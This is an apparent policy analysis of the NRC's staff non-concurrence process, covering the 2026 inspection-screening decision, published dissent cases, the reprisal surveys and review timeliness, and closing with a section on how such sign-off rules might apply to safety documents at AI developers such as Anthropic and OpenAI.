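The NRC released the paper on 18 February 2026 without the enclosure containing the non-concurrence. The commissioners voted over the following weeks. In its 25 March decision, which Herrera sent to King, the Commission approved the new screening criteria as the staff proposed.

Crowell voted for them too. He thought the old threshold had caused trouble from the start and that years of clarification and training had brought only short-term success. But he wrote that a "not-yet-known fraction" of deficiencies would disappear from inspection reports. That was a fair description, since the staff predicted fewer green findings in both the paper and the enclosure on screening but didn't estimate how many fewer in either. He wanted the staff to monitor the effects as they happened and report on them in 2028.

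The Commission rejected the plan to end the team inspection. It kept a smaller version, held every three years, with two fewer inspectors and a scope limited to corrective action programs. This met half of the concern that Crowell had relayed, but the objection probably wasn't the main reason for the decision. Wright wrote in *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014* that the Commission had debated this inspection several times in seven years and that he had long believed a team added value. He and Weaver (*Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*) voted to keep a team inspection without mentioning the non-concurrence.

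Marzano did too, and his reasoning was close to the objection's. In *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, Marzano (2026) warned that dropping the team inspection while raising the threshold might make a proactive process reactive. He may have taken this concern from the non-concurrence or reached it on his own.

The staff had proposed cutting engineering inspections to a yearly inspection of 175 hours, but the Commission went further and made it every three years. Crowell and Marzano had both wanted to keep the yearly inspection, which was one of the four protections the staff had relied on when concluding that the combined changes were safe. The Commission therefore strengthened one check on undetected problems but weakened another, and the staff's published answer to the combined-effect argument no longer fits the program the Commission approved.

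The Commission also ordered a broader assessment of the cumulative effects, due within 24 months of the final reactor rules under Executive Order 14300. If safety performance declines significantly, the staff can expand inspections again.

### What the staff did next

The staff put the new screening into the agency's inspection manual on 18 May 2026. According to a summary by Morgan Lewis, a deficiency in equipment for controlling accidents is minor if the equipment stayed operable without any help. It is a green finding if the equipment stayed operable only after repairs, a workaround, a change of procedure or a new analysis. This is somewhat stricter on operators than a rule that counts only broken equipment, and it matches one of the changes that the staff credited to colleagues' input.

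The worn cooling pump would still count as a minor issue if nobody had to do anything to keep it operable. An inspector who disagreed with such a result could take it to a review board, but the director of the Division of Reactor Oversight at headquarters has to approve the outcome, as well as any departure from the screening guidance. The same division drafted SECY-26-0014. Morgan Lewis thought the arrangement would strengthen headquarters' control over the regions, one of which had raised the formal objection.

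The staff have also revised the team inspection. Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, a set of NRC slides, describes the new version as having two inspectors cover one area, instead of four inspectors covering four areas. The new inspection takes an average of 35 hours a year at each site over the three-year cycle.

### A letter about safe shutdown

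In 2025 the NRC published a 31-page non-concurrence form with the tracking number NCP-2025-003 (ADAMS number ML25209A030), in a separate case from Region III's objection. The filers dated the form 16 April 2025. They objected to a letter about the BWRX-300, a small reactor designed by GE-Hitachi.

GE-Hitachi had asked the NRC in September 2024 to clarify how the regulation defining "safety-related" equipment applied to the design. The definition includes equipment that a plant relies on to shut down the reactor and keep it in "a safe shutdown condition" during and after the accidents the plant is designed to withstand. Safety-related equipment must meet special requirements for quality and reliability, so a less demanding definition of safe shutdown may reduce how much of a plant a company has to build to the highest standard.

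Managers in the Division of New and Renewed Licenses told the technical staff to draft a reply letter with a particular interpretation. Santosh Bhatt and Ryan Nolan, senior nuclear engineers, and Rebecca Patton, a branch chief, had contributed to the letter and refused to concur. Their 17-page argument makes up most of the form, the NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process* (2025). A fourth engineer, John Lehning, helped write the argument and agreed with all of it, but he wasn't on the concurrence list and is not listed on the form as a filer.

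The NRC redacted the exact condition in dispute, probably because GE-Hitachi considers details of its design proprietary, but left the rest of the argument readable. The objectors wrote that the agency had interpreted safe shutdown consistently for 50 years, and cited a 1975 letter to General Electric, later reviews of older plants, and the fire protection rules. They reviewed the approvals that GE-Hitachi had offered as precedents and found none convincing. They also believed the proposed letter contradicted a recent management decision on another staff objection.

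They also argued on procedural grounds that the staff had no authority to change the meaning of a regulation through a letter to one company. The change would affect every operating reactor, they said, but nobody seemed to have assessed those effects. The agency would have to make such a change through formal rulemaking, with public notice and an analysis of costs and benefits.

The objectors proposed other ways for GE-Hitachi to get the flexibility it wanted, such as applying for an exemption or developing a different technical measure to show that the plant was safe. An exemption would have limited the question to one design and left the general rule unchanged.

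Three supervisors commented in April. Greg Oberson wrote that he supported his employee's participation but had no responsibility for the letter, because the employee was on assignment elsewhere. Patton, who had objected herself and also supervised one of the engineers, said she agreed with the non-concurrence. Victor Cusumano wrote only that he had read and understood it.

Manny Sayoc coordinated the review, and Greg Bowman approved the answer on 14 July 2025, about 60 business days after the filing. The objectors met the division's managers several times and suggested changes to the letter. An expert in the NRC's research office helped Bowman, and agency lawyers reviewed the letter. Bowman concluded that the division had read the regulation correctly and that the letter needed no change. All three objectors continued to non-concur, and the NRC approved the redacted form for publication.

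### Extra paragraphs for a gas reactor assessment

The 2013 case involved a much smaller request. The Department of Energy and Idaho National Laboratory were planning the Next Generation Nuclear Plant, a reactor cooled by gas instead of water, and had sent the NRC their ideas on how to license it. Three NRC project managers, Carlson, Shea and Costa, helped write the staff's assessment of those ideas and initially concurred on it. In November 2013 they changed their minds because they thought the assessment left out something important.

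Their worry concerned a number in one of the department's papers. In 1990 the Commission had set a goal that the core of a reactor should suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation, or 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. That figure is a total. If the accidents that could damage the core have frequencies f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, the goal is

f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + … < 10⁻⁴.

Each accident must therefore be much rarer than the total. If 50 equally likely accidents could damage the core, each would have to happen less than once in 500,000 reactor-years. The objectors thought the department's use of the goal could mislead readers about which accidents a designer should plan for. Their proposed correction suggests that the department had not clearly distinguished the total frequency from the frequency of a single accident.

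Carlson and his colleagues had noticed the problem earlier but ignored it because the goal was written for water-cooled reactors and had little relevance to this design. Then they found material from a flood hazard workshop in which a commissioner had quoted a later Commission decision, from 2004. It suggested that designers of water-cooled reactors should consider initiating events as rare as 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. Carlson and his colleagues realised that future NRC readers, most of whom knew water-cooled reactors best, might notice the apparent conflict and trust the assessment less. They called their decision to ignore the problem "shortsighted" and drafted three paragraphs to fix it.

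The division director had already rejected the paragraphs by email on 7 November. The director thought the assessment made the staff's own position clear, and that the NRC could correct any applicant confused by the department's paper. In the form that became the NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process* record for NCP-2013-015, the objectors replied that they were worried about readers inside the agency. Their supervisor sided with the director, writing that the assessment was "already clear enough" and wasn't worth delaying.

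The assessment was delayed when managers decided to rewrite major sections of it because of other work at the agency, including its response to the Fukushima accident. Keeping to the schedule had been their main reason for refusing to add the three paragraphs. After the delay, they agreed to add two as drafted and a revised version of the third. Judging by the handwritten dates on the form, they signed this answer in June and July 2014.

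Somebody ticked both "concurred" and "continued to non-concur" as the outcome on the form. The handwritten names beside the boxes appear to show that Costa concurred, while Carlson and Shea did not. The form doesn't explain why Carlson and Shea kept objecting after management accepted their text and gave them nearly everything they had asked for. They may have disliked the revised third paragraph or the unrelated changes elsewhere.

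### How well management answered

Bowman's answer to the BWRX-300 objection is the most substantial of those published. He brought in an expert from another office, which the rules did not require, and responded under five headings, with a reason under each. However, some of the reasons do not address the hardest part of the question.

He wrote that he didn't need to review past approvals in detail because the regulation's requirements were what mattered. Companies might have met a stricter standard for their own convenience, he argued, and that wouldn't stop others from using the full flexibility of the rules. This is a reasonable point about companies' choices but a weaker reply to evidence of how the NRC itself had interpreted the regulation for decades. He also reviewed the regulatory history, but that passage is mostly redacted.

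The objectors had argued that the NRC should assess the effects across the industry before sending the letter. Bowman said the agency would consider future licensing actions on their own merits. The objectors had also claimed that the change legally required rulemaking. In the readable text, he responds only that he did not see the change as a relaxation of the requirements and that lawyers had reviewed the letter. He also thanked the supervisors for their "additional analysis", though they had written only a few short sentences and given no analysis.

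Under the NRC's standard, an independent reader should be able to understand the basis for the decision. An NRC engineer with access to the full form could probably follow Bowman's reasoning and decide whether it was right, but a member of the public can't because the redactions cover the question that the letter answered.

The answer on the gas reactor is clear and almost completely unredacted. Management openly said that it had turned down the paragraphs to avoid a delay, then accepted them when other revisions delayed the document anyway. It never really decided whether the objectors were right about NRC readers. The paragraphs improved the document, but without the other revisions the same argument would probably have failed.

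This case is useful for understanding deadlines because it involved almost no technical disagreement. Adding three paragraphs should have taken little time, and the staff had already drafted them, but management still preferred to issue the assessment without them. An objector who asks for a new analysis is asking for far more time and can expect more resistance.

Outsiders can judge only the staff's public reasoning for SECY-26-0014. That reasoning addresses the substance of the combined-effect argument but relies on a list of remaining inspections, with no estimate of how many problems they would catch. Management's answer to Region III may be better or worse than the public reasoning.

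### Whether the objection reached the decider

Region III's objection went to all the commissioners as an enclosure, and Crowell used it in his vote. The rule on sending forms to the Commission therefore worked as intended, even though the staff had barely described the dispute in the paper. However, none of the other three commissioners quoted above mentioned the objection. A fair summary of the argument in the main text would have made it harder to overlook.

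Bowman, the senior executive who decided the non-concurrence on the BWRX-300 letter, had clearly read the objectors' case. Their procedural complaint was that the staff lacked the authority to reinterpret the regulation. Bowman was himself a member of the staff, so he was ruling on a dispute about his own authority. The published form doesn't mention any referral to the Commission.

Bowman had also written the earlier decision that the objectors cited against the letter. He replied that the earlier decision depended on the circumstances of that case and set no precedent. He was well placed to interpret his own decision, but an approver who hadn't been involved would have had less reason to defend both decisions. He may have handled Region III's objection too. He concurred on SECY-26-0014 as director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, and under the 2020 rules the head of the lead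 office normally judges an objection to a paper that the EDO signs.

In the gas reactor case, the objection went first to managers who had already rejected the same text. The interim policy in force at the time allowed this. Nothing in the form indicates that the more senior reviewer who signed the answer reconsidered the original refusal, and by then there was little need to do so.

### Published cases are a selected sample

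The published cases are a selected sample, because a non-concurrence is released only if the employee wants it released and management approves. The document was changed in one case and left unchanged in another, but these cases don't show how a typical non-concurrence goes or how often objections succeed.

It is hard to guess whether this selection makes the process look better or worse than it is. Employees who lost may be more eager to publish their arguments, which would make the process look less effective. Managers may be more willing to release a form when their answer reads well, which would make the reviews look better. Disputes settled early, perhaps the most successful ones, are the least likely to leave a public record.

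A published record can also reveal little about the case. The cover page of the NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process Record for NCP-2013-010* identifies the disputed document only by its ADAMS number and gives no topic or outcome. According to a note on the page, the agency redacted the record before a "discretionary release".

The cases also predate the faster timetable of March 2026, which has an upper target of 15 business days. Bowman's review took about four times that long and involved several meetings, legal advice and an expert from another office.

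## How far staff use and trust the process, and what it costs in time

NRC employees file few non-concurrences. The NRC's conference poster *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment* charts the number filed each year from 2007 to 2019 on a scale that stops at 25, so presumably no year exceeded that. Even 25 would be fewer than one for every 100 employees, since nearly 3,000 people answered a staff survey in 2012. DPOs are rarer still, and their chart stops at 10.

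The NRC Office of the Inspector General found 20 non-concurrence forms from the first three years of the process. The case numbers on published forms give a rough idea of how many were filed in some later years, if the NRC assigns the numbers in order.

| Period | Non-concurrences | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2007 to March 2010 | At least 20, or about 7 a year | Auditors' searches |
| 2013, to November | At least 15 | NCP-2013-015 |
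| 2019, to October | At least 6 | NCP-2019-006 |
| 2025, to October | At least 6 | NCP-2025-006 |

The number of cases appears to have risen until 2013 and then fallen, which fits King's estimate that the whole program now handles about ten cases a year or fewer. But the auditors thought they might have missed some early forms, and a dispute that ends during screening may never get a case number.

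### Why a low count is hard to interpret

Harrison concluded in 2018 that the number of filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons, so it doesn't measure how well the process works. Suppose reviewers in each of two offices disagree with ten drafts a year and file non-concurrences on two of them. In one office, managers fix the other eight drafts after talking with the reviewers. In the other, reviewers concur on the remaining eight against their own judgment because they fear a bad appraisal.

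To tell these situations apart, the NRC would have to find employees who disagreed with a document but didn't file a non-concurrence, and ask them what happened next. It could also count requests for removal from concurrence, which currently need no form. If those requests rose while non-concurrences fell, staff would probably be avoiding the process rather than agreeing more.

Harrison suggested judging each case by how well the participants had kept to the agency's values and leadership principles. That would catch a manager who bullied an objector, but it could miss a wrong decision reached courteously.

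Low use isn't necessarily a reason to abandon the process. The people Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the NRC would keep both formal routes even if no objection ever changed a decision, because it values giving staff a way to get a formal response.

### The Inspector General's audit of 2010

Between February and June 2010, the Inspector General's auditors interviewed 43 people who had taken part in non-concurrences: 17 filers, 14 document sponsors (the managers who reviewed objections under the interim policy) and 12 document signers. They also checked the forms they could find and compared filers' performance appraisals before and after filing.

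The 17 filers were fairly senior. None was below grade GG-13, and 11 were at GG-15, the top of the general pay scale, or in the senior ranks above it. Senior staff may review more of the documents that cause disputes, and junior staff may feel less able to object.

Many participants did not understand the process:

| Problem | Filers (17) | Sponsors (14) | Signers (12) | All (43) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
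| Misunderstood their rights, roles or responsibilities | 14 | 12 | 4 | 30 |
| Misunderstood the purpose of the process | 11 | 3 | 8 | 22 |
| Found the instructions incomplete | 15 | 10 | 7 | 32 |

The sponsors' confusion probably did the most harm, because sponsors ran the reviews. Several filled in and submitted the form on the filer's behalf, and some decided for themselves whether the form should be public. The auditors concluded that staff generally implemented the process as intended, which seems generous given these results.

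Filers and signers also judged success differently. Some filers thought the process had worked if management considered their view, while some signers thought it was enough that someone had raised a view. Those signers could be satisfied with a review that never addressed the argument.

In fiscal year 2010, the NRC budgeted only $3,000 and the equivalent of one and a half full-time employees for both formal routes together. Nobody had a complete list of non-concurrences. When the auditors searched ADAMS using the label the rules required, they found only seven forms.

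They made eight recommendations to the EDO:

- Define what management expects of the process and tell staff.
- Add detail to the directive on feedback to filers, timing, the form, people's roles and the advisers available in each office.
- Issue the final directive by the end of 2011.
- Offer training that staff can take online at any time.
- Keep the list of advisers up to date.
- Find all the forms filed so far and store them in one place.
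- Set up a system for collecting and reviewing new forms.
- Assess the process regularly.

The final directive came out in March 2014, more than two years after the auditors' deadline and nine months after the agency's own planned date. The NRC seems to have eventually followed most of the auditors' other advice. It began numbering cases, assessed the process in 2014 and 2018, and put training online.

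Some filers told the auditors that their performance ratings had fallen because they filed. The auditors found three cases in which a filer got a lower rating in the period right after filing, but nothing in the appraisals linked the two. Three cases are hard to interpret without knowing how many filers' ratings rose or how often other employees' ratings fall. The lack of a stated link is weak evidence against retaliation, since a manager who was punishing someone for a non-concurrence would be unlikely to write that in the appraisal.

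### What staff say in surveys

Every few years, the Inspector General surveys the whole workforce about safety culture. Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that monitors nuclear safety, publicized the results of three of these surveys in *Chillin' at the NRC* (2015). He dated them to 2005, 2009 and 2012, but the Inspector General's audit dates the first to 2006.

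Lochbaum reported that 91 percent of respondents knew about the two formal routes by 2012, so ignorance of them probably doesn't explain the low number of filings. He found that 69 percent were willing to use them, 15 percent would not use a DPO, and 18 percent thought using one would hurt their careers. Only 61 percent believed that staff could tell the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal.

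Lochbaum concluded that 39 percent of NRC workers did not believe they could do this. This slightly overstates the result, because the survey let people answer that they were unsure, and the figure presumably includes those who did.

The NRC published later results in its study of reprisal, which staff completed before the agency's tasking memorandum of June 2018. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) contains the study, with some passages removed. Lochbaum had made the request. The study's figures put his 61 percent in the middle of a long improvement:

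| Staff who agreed | Earlier survey | Later survey |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe to speak up at the NRC | 45% (1998) | 77% (2015) |
| Staff can take the truth up the chain without fear of reprisal | 37% (2002) | 64% (2015) |
| Management actively tries to detect and prevent retaliation | 57% (2012) | 49% (2015) |

Results on the first two questions improved mostly before 2009 and didn't change significantly after that. The third question is about something most employees can't observe, and 36 percent said they didn't know. Even so, an eight-point fall in three years suggests that staff were losing confidence in management's efforts.

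According to the study, about a third of employees in 2015 thought the two formal routes harmed career development and about half didn't know, but Lochbaum's figure for the DPO program three years earlier was 18 percent. The study may have reported the favourable answers as unfavourable ones, which seems more likely than a near doubling in the share who expected harm. The survey asked whether staff agreed that using the process had *no* negative effect. If half were unsure and 18 percent expected harm, about a third would have expected none.

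In a 2015 survey, about 62 percent of staff said they would be willing to use one of the formal routes, and about 15 percent said they would not. Of the unwilling, 82 percent mentioned fear of negative consequences, so roughly one employee in eight would avoid these routes at least partly out of fear. The remaining 23 percent were unsure and were not asked why.

Results from the federal government's annual survey were similar. In 2017, 69 percent of NRC respondents said they could raise concerns or different opinions without fear of negative consequences, up from 65 percent in 2016. The response rate also rose, from 62 to 76 percent, so some of the improvement may be due to a different mix of respondents.

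### How the NRC compares with the plants it regulates

Lochbaum compared the NRC's results with a survey at Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor that the agency kept shut until 2004, partly because the owner had not restored a proper safety culture. In that survey, 70 percent of workers felt free to raise concerns with management, while 69 percent of staff at the NRC were willing to use its formal routes. The comparison is unfair to the NRC because filing a formal objection takes more nerve than talking to a manager.

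When 20 percent or more of a plant's employees report a fear of retaliation, the NRC has historically treated this as a possible problem for the plant's management to address. The agency's own study combined the two staff surveys and estimated that about 20 percent of NRC employees thought speaking up could lead to reprisal, roughly the level that would make the NRC look more closely at a power company.

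### What filers report

The NRC also sent two anonymous surveys to people who had used the formal routes. The first went to employees whose non-concurrences closed between 2007 and 2013, or whose DPOs closed between 2005 and 2013. The second covered cases closed from 2014 to 2016.

Many respondents believed they had suffered for filing. Some thought they had received worse appraisals, missed career opportunities or been left out of work activities. The questionnaire also covered verbal abuse, cancelled training and a "cold shoulder" from colleagues. In the second survey, fewer of the people who had filed non-concurrences thought their appraisals had suffered, but the response rate had also fallen.

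The NRC removed the percentages before releasing the study because so few people had filed that readers might have identified individuals. The released study therefore shows that perceived reprisal was common among those who replied, but doesn't give the percentage. People who felt badly treated may have been more likely to reply, although some may have been too worried to.

The study gave perceptions of reprisal as much weight as proven cases. An employee whose training is cancelled for budget reasons may believe it was punishment, and if the story spreads, colleagues may keep quiet about their own objections. The surveys are therefore worth taking seriously even though they can't prove reprisal, because they can show that some staff think filing is too risky.

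Lochbaum (2018) reports in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* that the study's main author, Renee Pedersen, had managed both formal programs for many years. His title goes further than the study, which concluded that fear of reprisal may keep staff from raising concerns, but that the data did not conclusively show pervasive reprisal or a chilled work environment. The NRC defines a chilled work environment as a chilling effect that goes beyond isolated cases.

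### Protections against reprisal

The NRC's directives forbid reprisal against anyone who uses the formal routes. The study counted harassment by colleagues as reprisal, as well as a demotion or a bad appraisal from a manager. Managers must act on an allegation of reprisal and make sure a proposed personnel action isn't a punishment for filing.

However, the directives give nobody the authority to investigate. The program manager who accepted a non-concurrence can't look into a complaint that someone has punished the filer for it. The employee has to take that complaint elsewhere, and the main options have limits:

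| Who hears the complaint | Who can complain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The NRC's Inspector General | Any employee | May refer the complaint back to the managers involved |
| The Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency | Federal employees | Deals mainly with whistleblowing, so a technical disagreement may not qualify |
| The union grievance procedure | Employees in the bargaining unit | Doesn't cover harassment by a fellow member of the unit |
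| The NRC's administrative grievance procedure | Other employees | May involve the managers accused of reprisal |
| The Department of Labor | Unclear | Its own guide suggests it probably can't investigate the NRC |

Staff may no longer be able to contest retaliation through the union. The bargaining agreement specifically banned retaliation for taking part in the non-concurrence process, but in 2025 the NRC began removing references to that agreement from its directives.

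The Department of Labor route was confusing even before that. It is based on the Energy Reorganization Act, which protects nuclear workers who report safety problems. The NRC told its staff in 2014 and 2015 that the act covered them, then removed that statement from training in 2017 because the legal position was unsettled. An employee who remembered the old training could easily have complained to the wrong agency.

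The NRC also has an anti-harassment policy with clear procedures for reporting and investigating complaints, but it covers only harassment over characteristics such as race, sex or disability. It doesn't protect a seismologist whose colleagues shun her for objecting to a licence amendment, and staff had been confused about this limit for years.

The study's staff asked four NRC offices and the union how many complaints they had received of reprisal over differing views, and counted about five in three years. Some may have been the same complaint passed between offices, and the staff couldn't find out how the cases ended. By comparison, the agency received around 30 complaints a year under its anti-harassment policy and looked into all of them.

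Five complaints are weak evidence that reprisal is rare. Staff file few non-concurrences, and the study suggested that victims may not complain because they expect disbelief, inaction or more retaliation. The union said in 2017 that it was still hearing from employees who were afraid to raise issues. In the NRC's exit surveys from January 2014 to March 2017, 7 percent of departing employees who responded named fear of reprisal as a factor in leaving.

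The NRC does far more to investigate retaliation at the companies it regulates than retaliation against its own staff. It received about 150 allegations of discrimination a year, mostly from employees and contractors of those companies, and investigated about 40. It has issued fines and orders over such cases. The agency therefore had the expertise to run a similar system for its own employees.

### What the NRC did about the reprisal study

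The study offered nine ideas, including a dedicated anti-reprisal policy and a survey with a direct question about whether staff had experienced reprisal. Earlier surveys of the whole workforce had covered only the general climate. Several members of the study's working group thought that a new policy, an advisory review panel and more training were unnecessary or inappropriate.

The EDO at the time took up seven of the nine recommendations. The most important was a neutral fact-finding process for employees who believed they had faced retaliation for using the formal routes. In early 2019, the agency was still choosing how to do this and expected to decide by June, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*. It is unclear whether the process ever started.

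The NRC planned to hold a month of talks and events about differing views in April 2019 and to train supervisors annually on whistleblower complaints. It also agreed to set up an advisory group on differing views, but had not yet done so. The Inspector General's next survey, which might have included the new questions about reprisal, was delayed from fiscal year 2019 to 2020.

In the same report, the NRC said that a group of its managers had reviewed the recent surveys, found neutral to slightly positive trends in willingness to use the program, and recommended no further action. That may be accurate for willingness, but it leaves out that staff had become less confident that management was trying to prevent retaliation. Events and training can tell staff about their rights, but those who fear their manager mostly need to know that an independent person will investigate.

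### The complaints behind the 2018 improvement project

Harrison's improvement project ran from March to November 2018. It covered the formal routes themselves rather than the climate around them, which was the subject of the reprisal study. He drew on past reviews and interviewed senior managers, people from each role in a case, and staff who volunteered. He also spoke to outsiders, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute and two power companies.

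Harrison collected more than 400 concerns and 200 suggestions. Because some interviewees had volunteered, the number of complaints about a topic doesn't show how many employees shared them. The interviewees were varied enough, though, to give a good idea of what each side wanted. Filers wanted a better review, while executives wanted a faster one. Harrison called this conflict the project's biggest challenge, because the processes had to become more effective while using fewer staff hours.

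Harrison wanted to avoid cases where an employee has a good objection but never raises it, and cases where the employee raises it but fails to change a decision that ought to change. He thought the second kind made the first more likely, because staff who believe the process is ineffective see less point in using it. So fear may not be the only reason staff don't use the process, even if most of those who refuse mention fear.

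In his view, poor interpersonal skills were a root cause of many of the biggest problems. He expected an ombudsman, or someone with similar skills, to do more good than any other change. He also recommended training in conflict resolution and a good-practice guide with sample objections.

Treating filers more courteously would probably help, because a filer who feels respected is more likely to accept a decision and less likely to warn colleagues against filing. But courtesy doesn't make an approver independent, and Harrison's emphasis on people skills may have made the lack of independence look like a smaller problem than it was.

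### How long a case takes and what it costs

Few figures exist on how long non-concurrences take. Harrison found that the agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about slow handling, but his report gives no durations. The best available figure is the historical one of 59 business days, which the NRC used to justify its 2026 changes. Bowman's review of the BWRX-300 letter took about as long.

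It is even less clear how many staff hours each case takes. In 2018, Harrison recommended that the NRC start recording these hours, perhaps by sending participants a questionnaire when a case closed, which suggests that nobody had been recording them. The NRC has not published an average since then.

A faster review can take more staff time. If a coordinator spends 40 hours on a case over 12 weeks, the document waits 12 weeks for one week of work. Under the 2026 approach, one person working only on that case for 15 business days would spend about 120 hours. The document would be ready much sooner, but the review would take three times as much work. The agency's new targets measure only the delay, so they can't show whether the program now takes less staff time.

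### The case for matching effort to safety significance

In *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, published by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance in October 2025, Lutz and Cole argued for scaling reviews to the importance of the issue. They wrote that the NRC had historically given every differing professional opinion (DPO) equal weight, however small the risk, and that some DPO reviews took years and kept specialists away from more important safety work. They also wrote that some filers only wanted the agency to record their view, not to overturn the decision.

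They suggested borrowing from an inspection procedure. When an inspector questions whether a plant meets the terms of its licence, the NRC can limit or end the review once it decides that the issue has very low safety significance. It must record its reasons and can reopen the question if new information appears. Under a similar procedure for non-concurrences, an objection to the wording of a minor inspection report, for example, would get a short written answer instead of several meetings.

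The argument is sensible up to a point, since specialists have limited time and trivial disputes leave them less of it for serious ones. The written reasons in the inspection procedure are also a useful safeguard, because an objector could challenge them.

The evidence came from a closed workshop in June 2025 and separate interviews, all with former NRC people. Of the 26 former positions listed for the participants, 20 were commissioner or manager roles and only one was an engineer role. People who have had to decide these cases naturally notice how much time they take. Some participants complained that differing professional opinions (DPOs) dragged on because managers "aren't technical enough to quash staff." A manager who can't answer a specialist's argument may need expert help, but that doesn't mean the argument deserves less time.

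Lutz and Cole also reported a former commissioner's remark that risk is "in the eye of the beholder". For that reason, ranking an objection's significance at the start can prejudge it.

In 2018, Harrison had looked for a way to keep both formal routes as open as before but save time once a case was filed. For example, an office director could decide a DPO without a panel if it repeated an old issue, contained no new information and had already received a thorough review. This is safer than ranking cases by significance alone, because managers can check fairly objectively whether an issue has come up before.

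### Whether speed discourages dissent

Faster handling could make staff more willing to object. Harrison listed the length of DPO cases as one possible reason people are reluctant to file them. An employee who objects to a draft may spend weeks working beside colleagues who want to finish it, and a quick answer would shorten that time. It would also give managers less reason to blame the objector for a missed deadline.

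However, the pressure that produced the faster timetable may discourage staff from using the process. The reprisal study cited research by the Ethics Resource Center, a nonprofit, which found that employees feared retaliation more when they were worried about schedules, their jobs or their careers. The study included this finding because the NRC was then going through an efficiency drive called Project Aim. In the 2015 survey, the share of staff who thought they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation fell by five points. The timing is consistent with Project Aim having caused the drop, but the study didn't show that it did.

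Conditions in 2026 look similar or worse. The agency is reorganising, rewriting many of its rules and working to strict licensing deadlines. Morale was already low in 2023, when, according to Lutz and Cole, the NRC ranked 23rd of 26 medium-sized federal agencies as a place to work, after ranking first between 2007 and 2010. An employee who is unsure of keeping their job and thinks an objection will delay an important project has good reasons to stay quiet, even if the review takes only two weeks.

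The NRC's current message to staff is mixed. Its *Leadership, Excellence, Accountability, and Discipline Framework*, a guide to expected behaviour, tells employees to speak up when something is wrong and supervisors to make it safe to offer differing views. It also tells supervisors to match their effort to the significance of the work, much as the new screening does for objections. But it expects all employees to "carry forward" decisions once they are made, and describes a culture in which everyone fully supports the final decision even when they see things differently.

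The 2020 rules already required objectors to carry out a decision. Fully supporting it goes further, because under those rules an employee could do the work while remaining on record as disagreeing. The guide doesn't mention non-concurrences, so it may not be intended to change this. A cautious employee could still read it as a hint that someone who keeps objecting to the end is a poor team player. In a 1994 survey, staff used much the same words to explain why they thought filing a formal objection was bad for their careers.

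It is not yet clear how staff have responded to the faster timetable. If the NRC gives lawmakers the non-concurrences they asked for in September 2026, the files might at least show how many employees have objected to the new rules and how long management took to answer them.

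## What the process suggests for sign-off at AI developers

AI developers make some of their most important safety decisions by approving documents. Before a company releases a powerful model, its staff test whether the model could, for example, help someone make a chemical weapon or break into secure computer systems. They write up the results, and senior people decide whether the model is below a danger threshold or, if it isn't, whether the safeguards are strong enough. The people who must review or approve such a document make up the company's sign-off chain. How the NRC's rules would work in a sign-off chain has to be inferred, because there is no evidence from a trial.

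### Who signs at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its sign-off process in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, the main document is the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Staff experts assess the risks and write the report. The company then collects internal feedback on weak methods and missing evidence, and usually asks trusted outsiders for feedback too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, read the report and the feedback and make the final decision.

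Afterwards they send the decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can request outside reviews. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

An employee's criticism can therefore reach the board in writing, which many companies would not offer. But Anthropic doesn't ask each expert to record agreement with the report, and neither its procedures for Risk Reports nor its governance commitments require anyone to answer a particular critic.

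Anthropic's staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they prefer. The company promises to investigate and to protect them from retaliation. Anthropic (2026) announced in March that employees could also make informal inquiries about possible violations. These routes resemble the NRC's separate channel for misconduct. If everyone followed the rules but an evaluator still thinks a finding is wrong, the evaluator has no violation to report.

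OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. It can recommend release, more testing or stronger protections, according to the company's April 2025 announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The framework requires adequate safeguards before release for models at its High threshold, and also during development for models at its Critical threshold.

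The group can therefore disagree with a planned release, but OpenAI's overview of the chain doesn't make clear what happens when one specialist disagrees with the group. Outsiders also may not know who the members are. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an article from the same month, noted that the framework did not name the members, who were OpenAI staff.

OpenAI's sign-off chain may soon change. In May 2026, the company still called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), but by August it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

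### Giving reviewers something to refuse

A developer that wanted a non-concurrence process would first need to ask staff to concur on documents. It could give each safety document a concurrence page like the NRC's. For example, the cyber evaluator would vouch for the cyber tests, and a safeguards engineer would vouch for the filters that block dangerous requests.

The objection would have to identify the model version as well as the draft. Developers may keep training a model while colleagues test it, so a finding about last week's version may not hold for the one customers get. It would also help if the draft separated its claims. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* does this for misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its developer didn't intend. A reviewer who thought the report had missed a threat could object to Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient, and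 concur on the rest.

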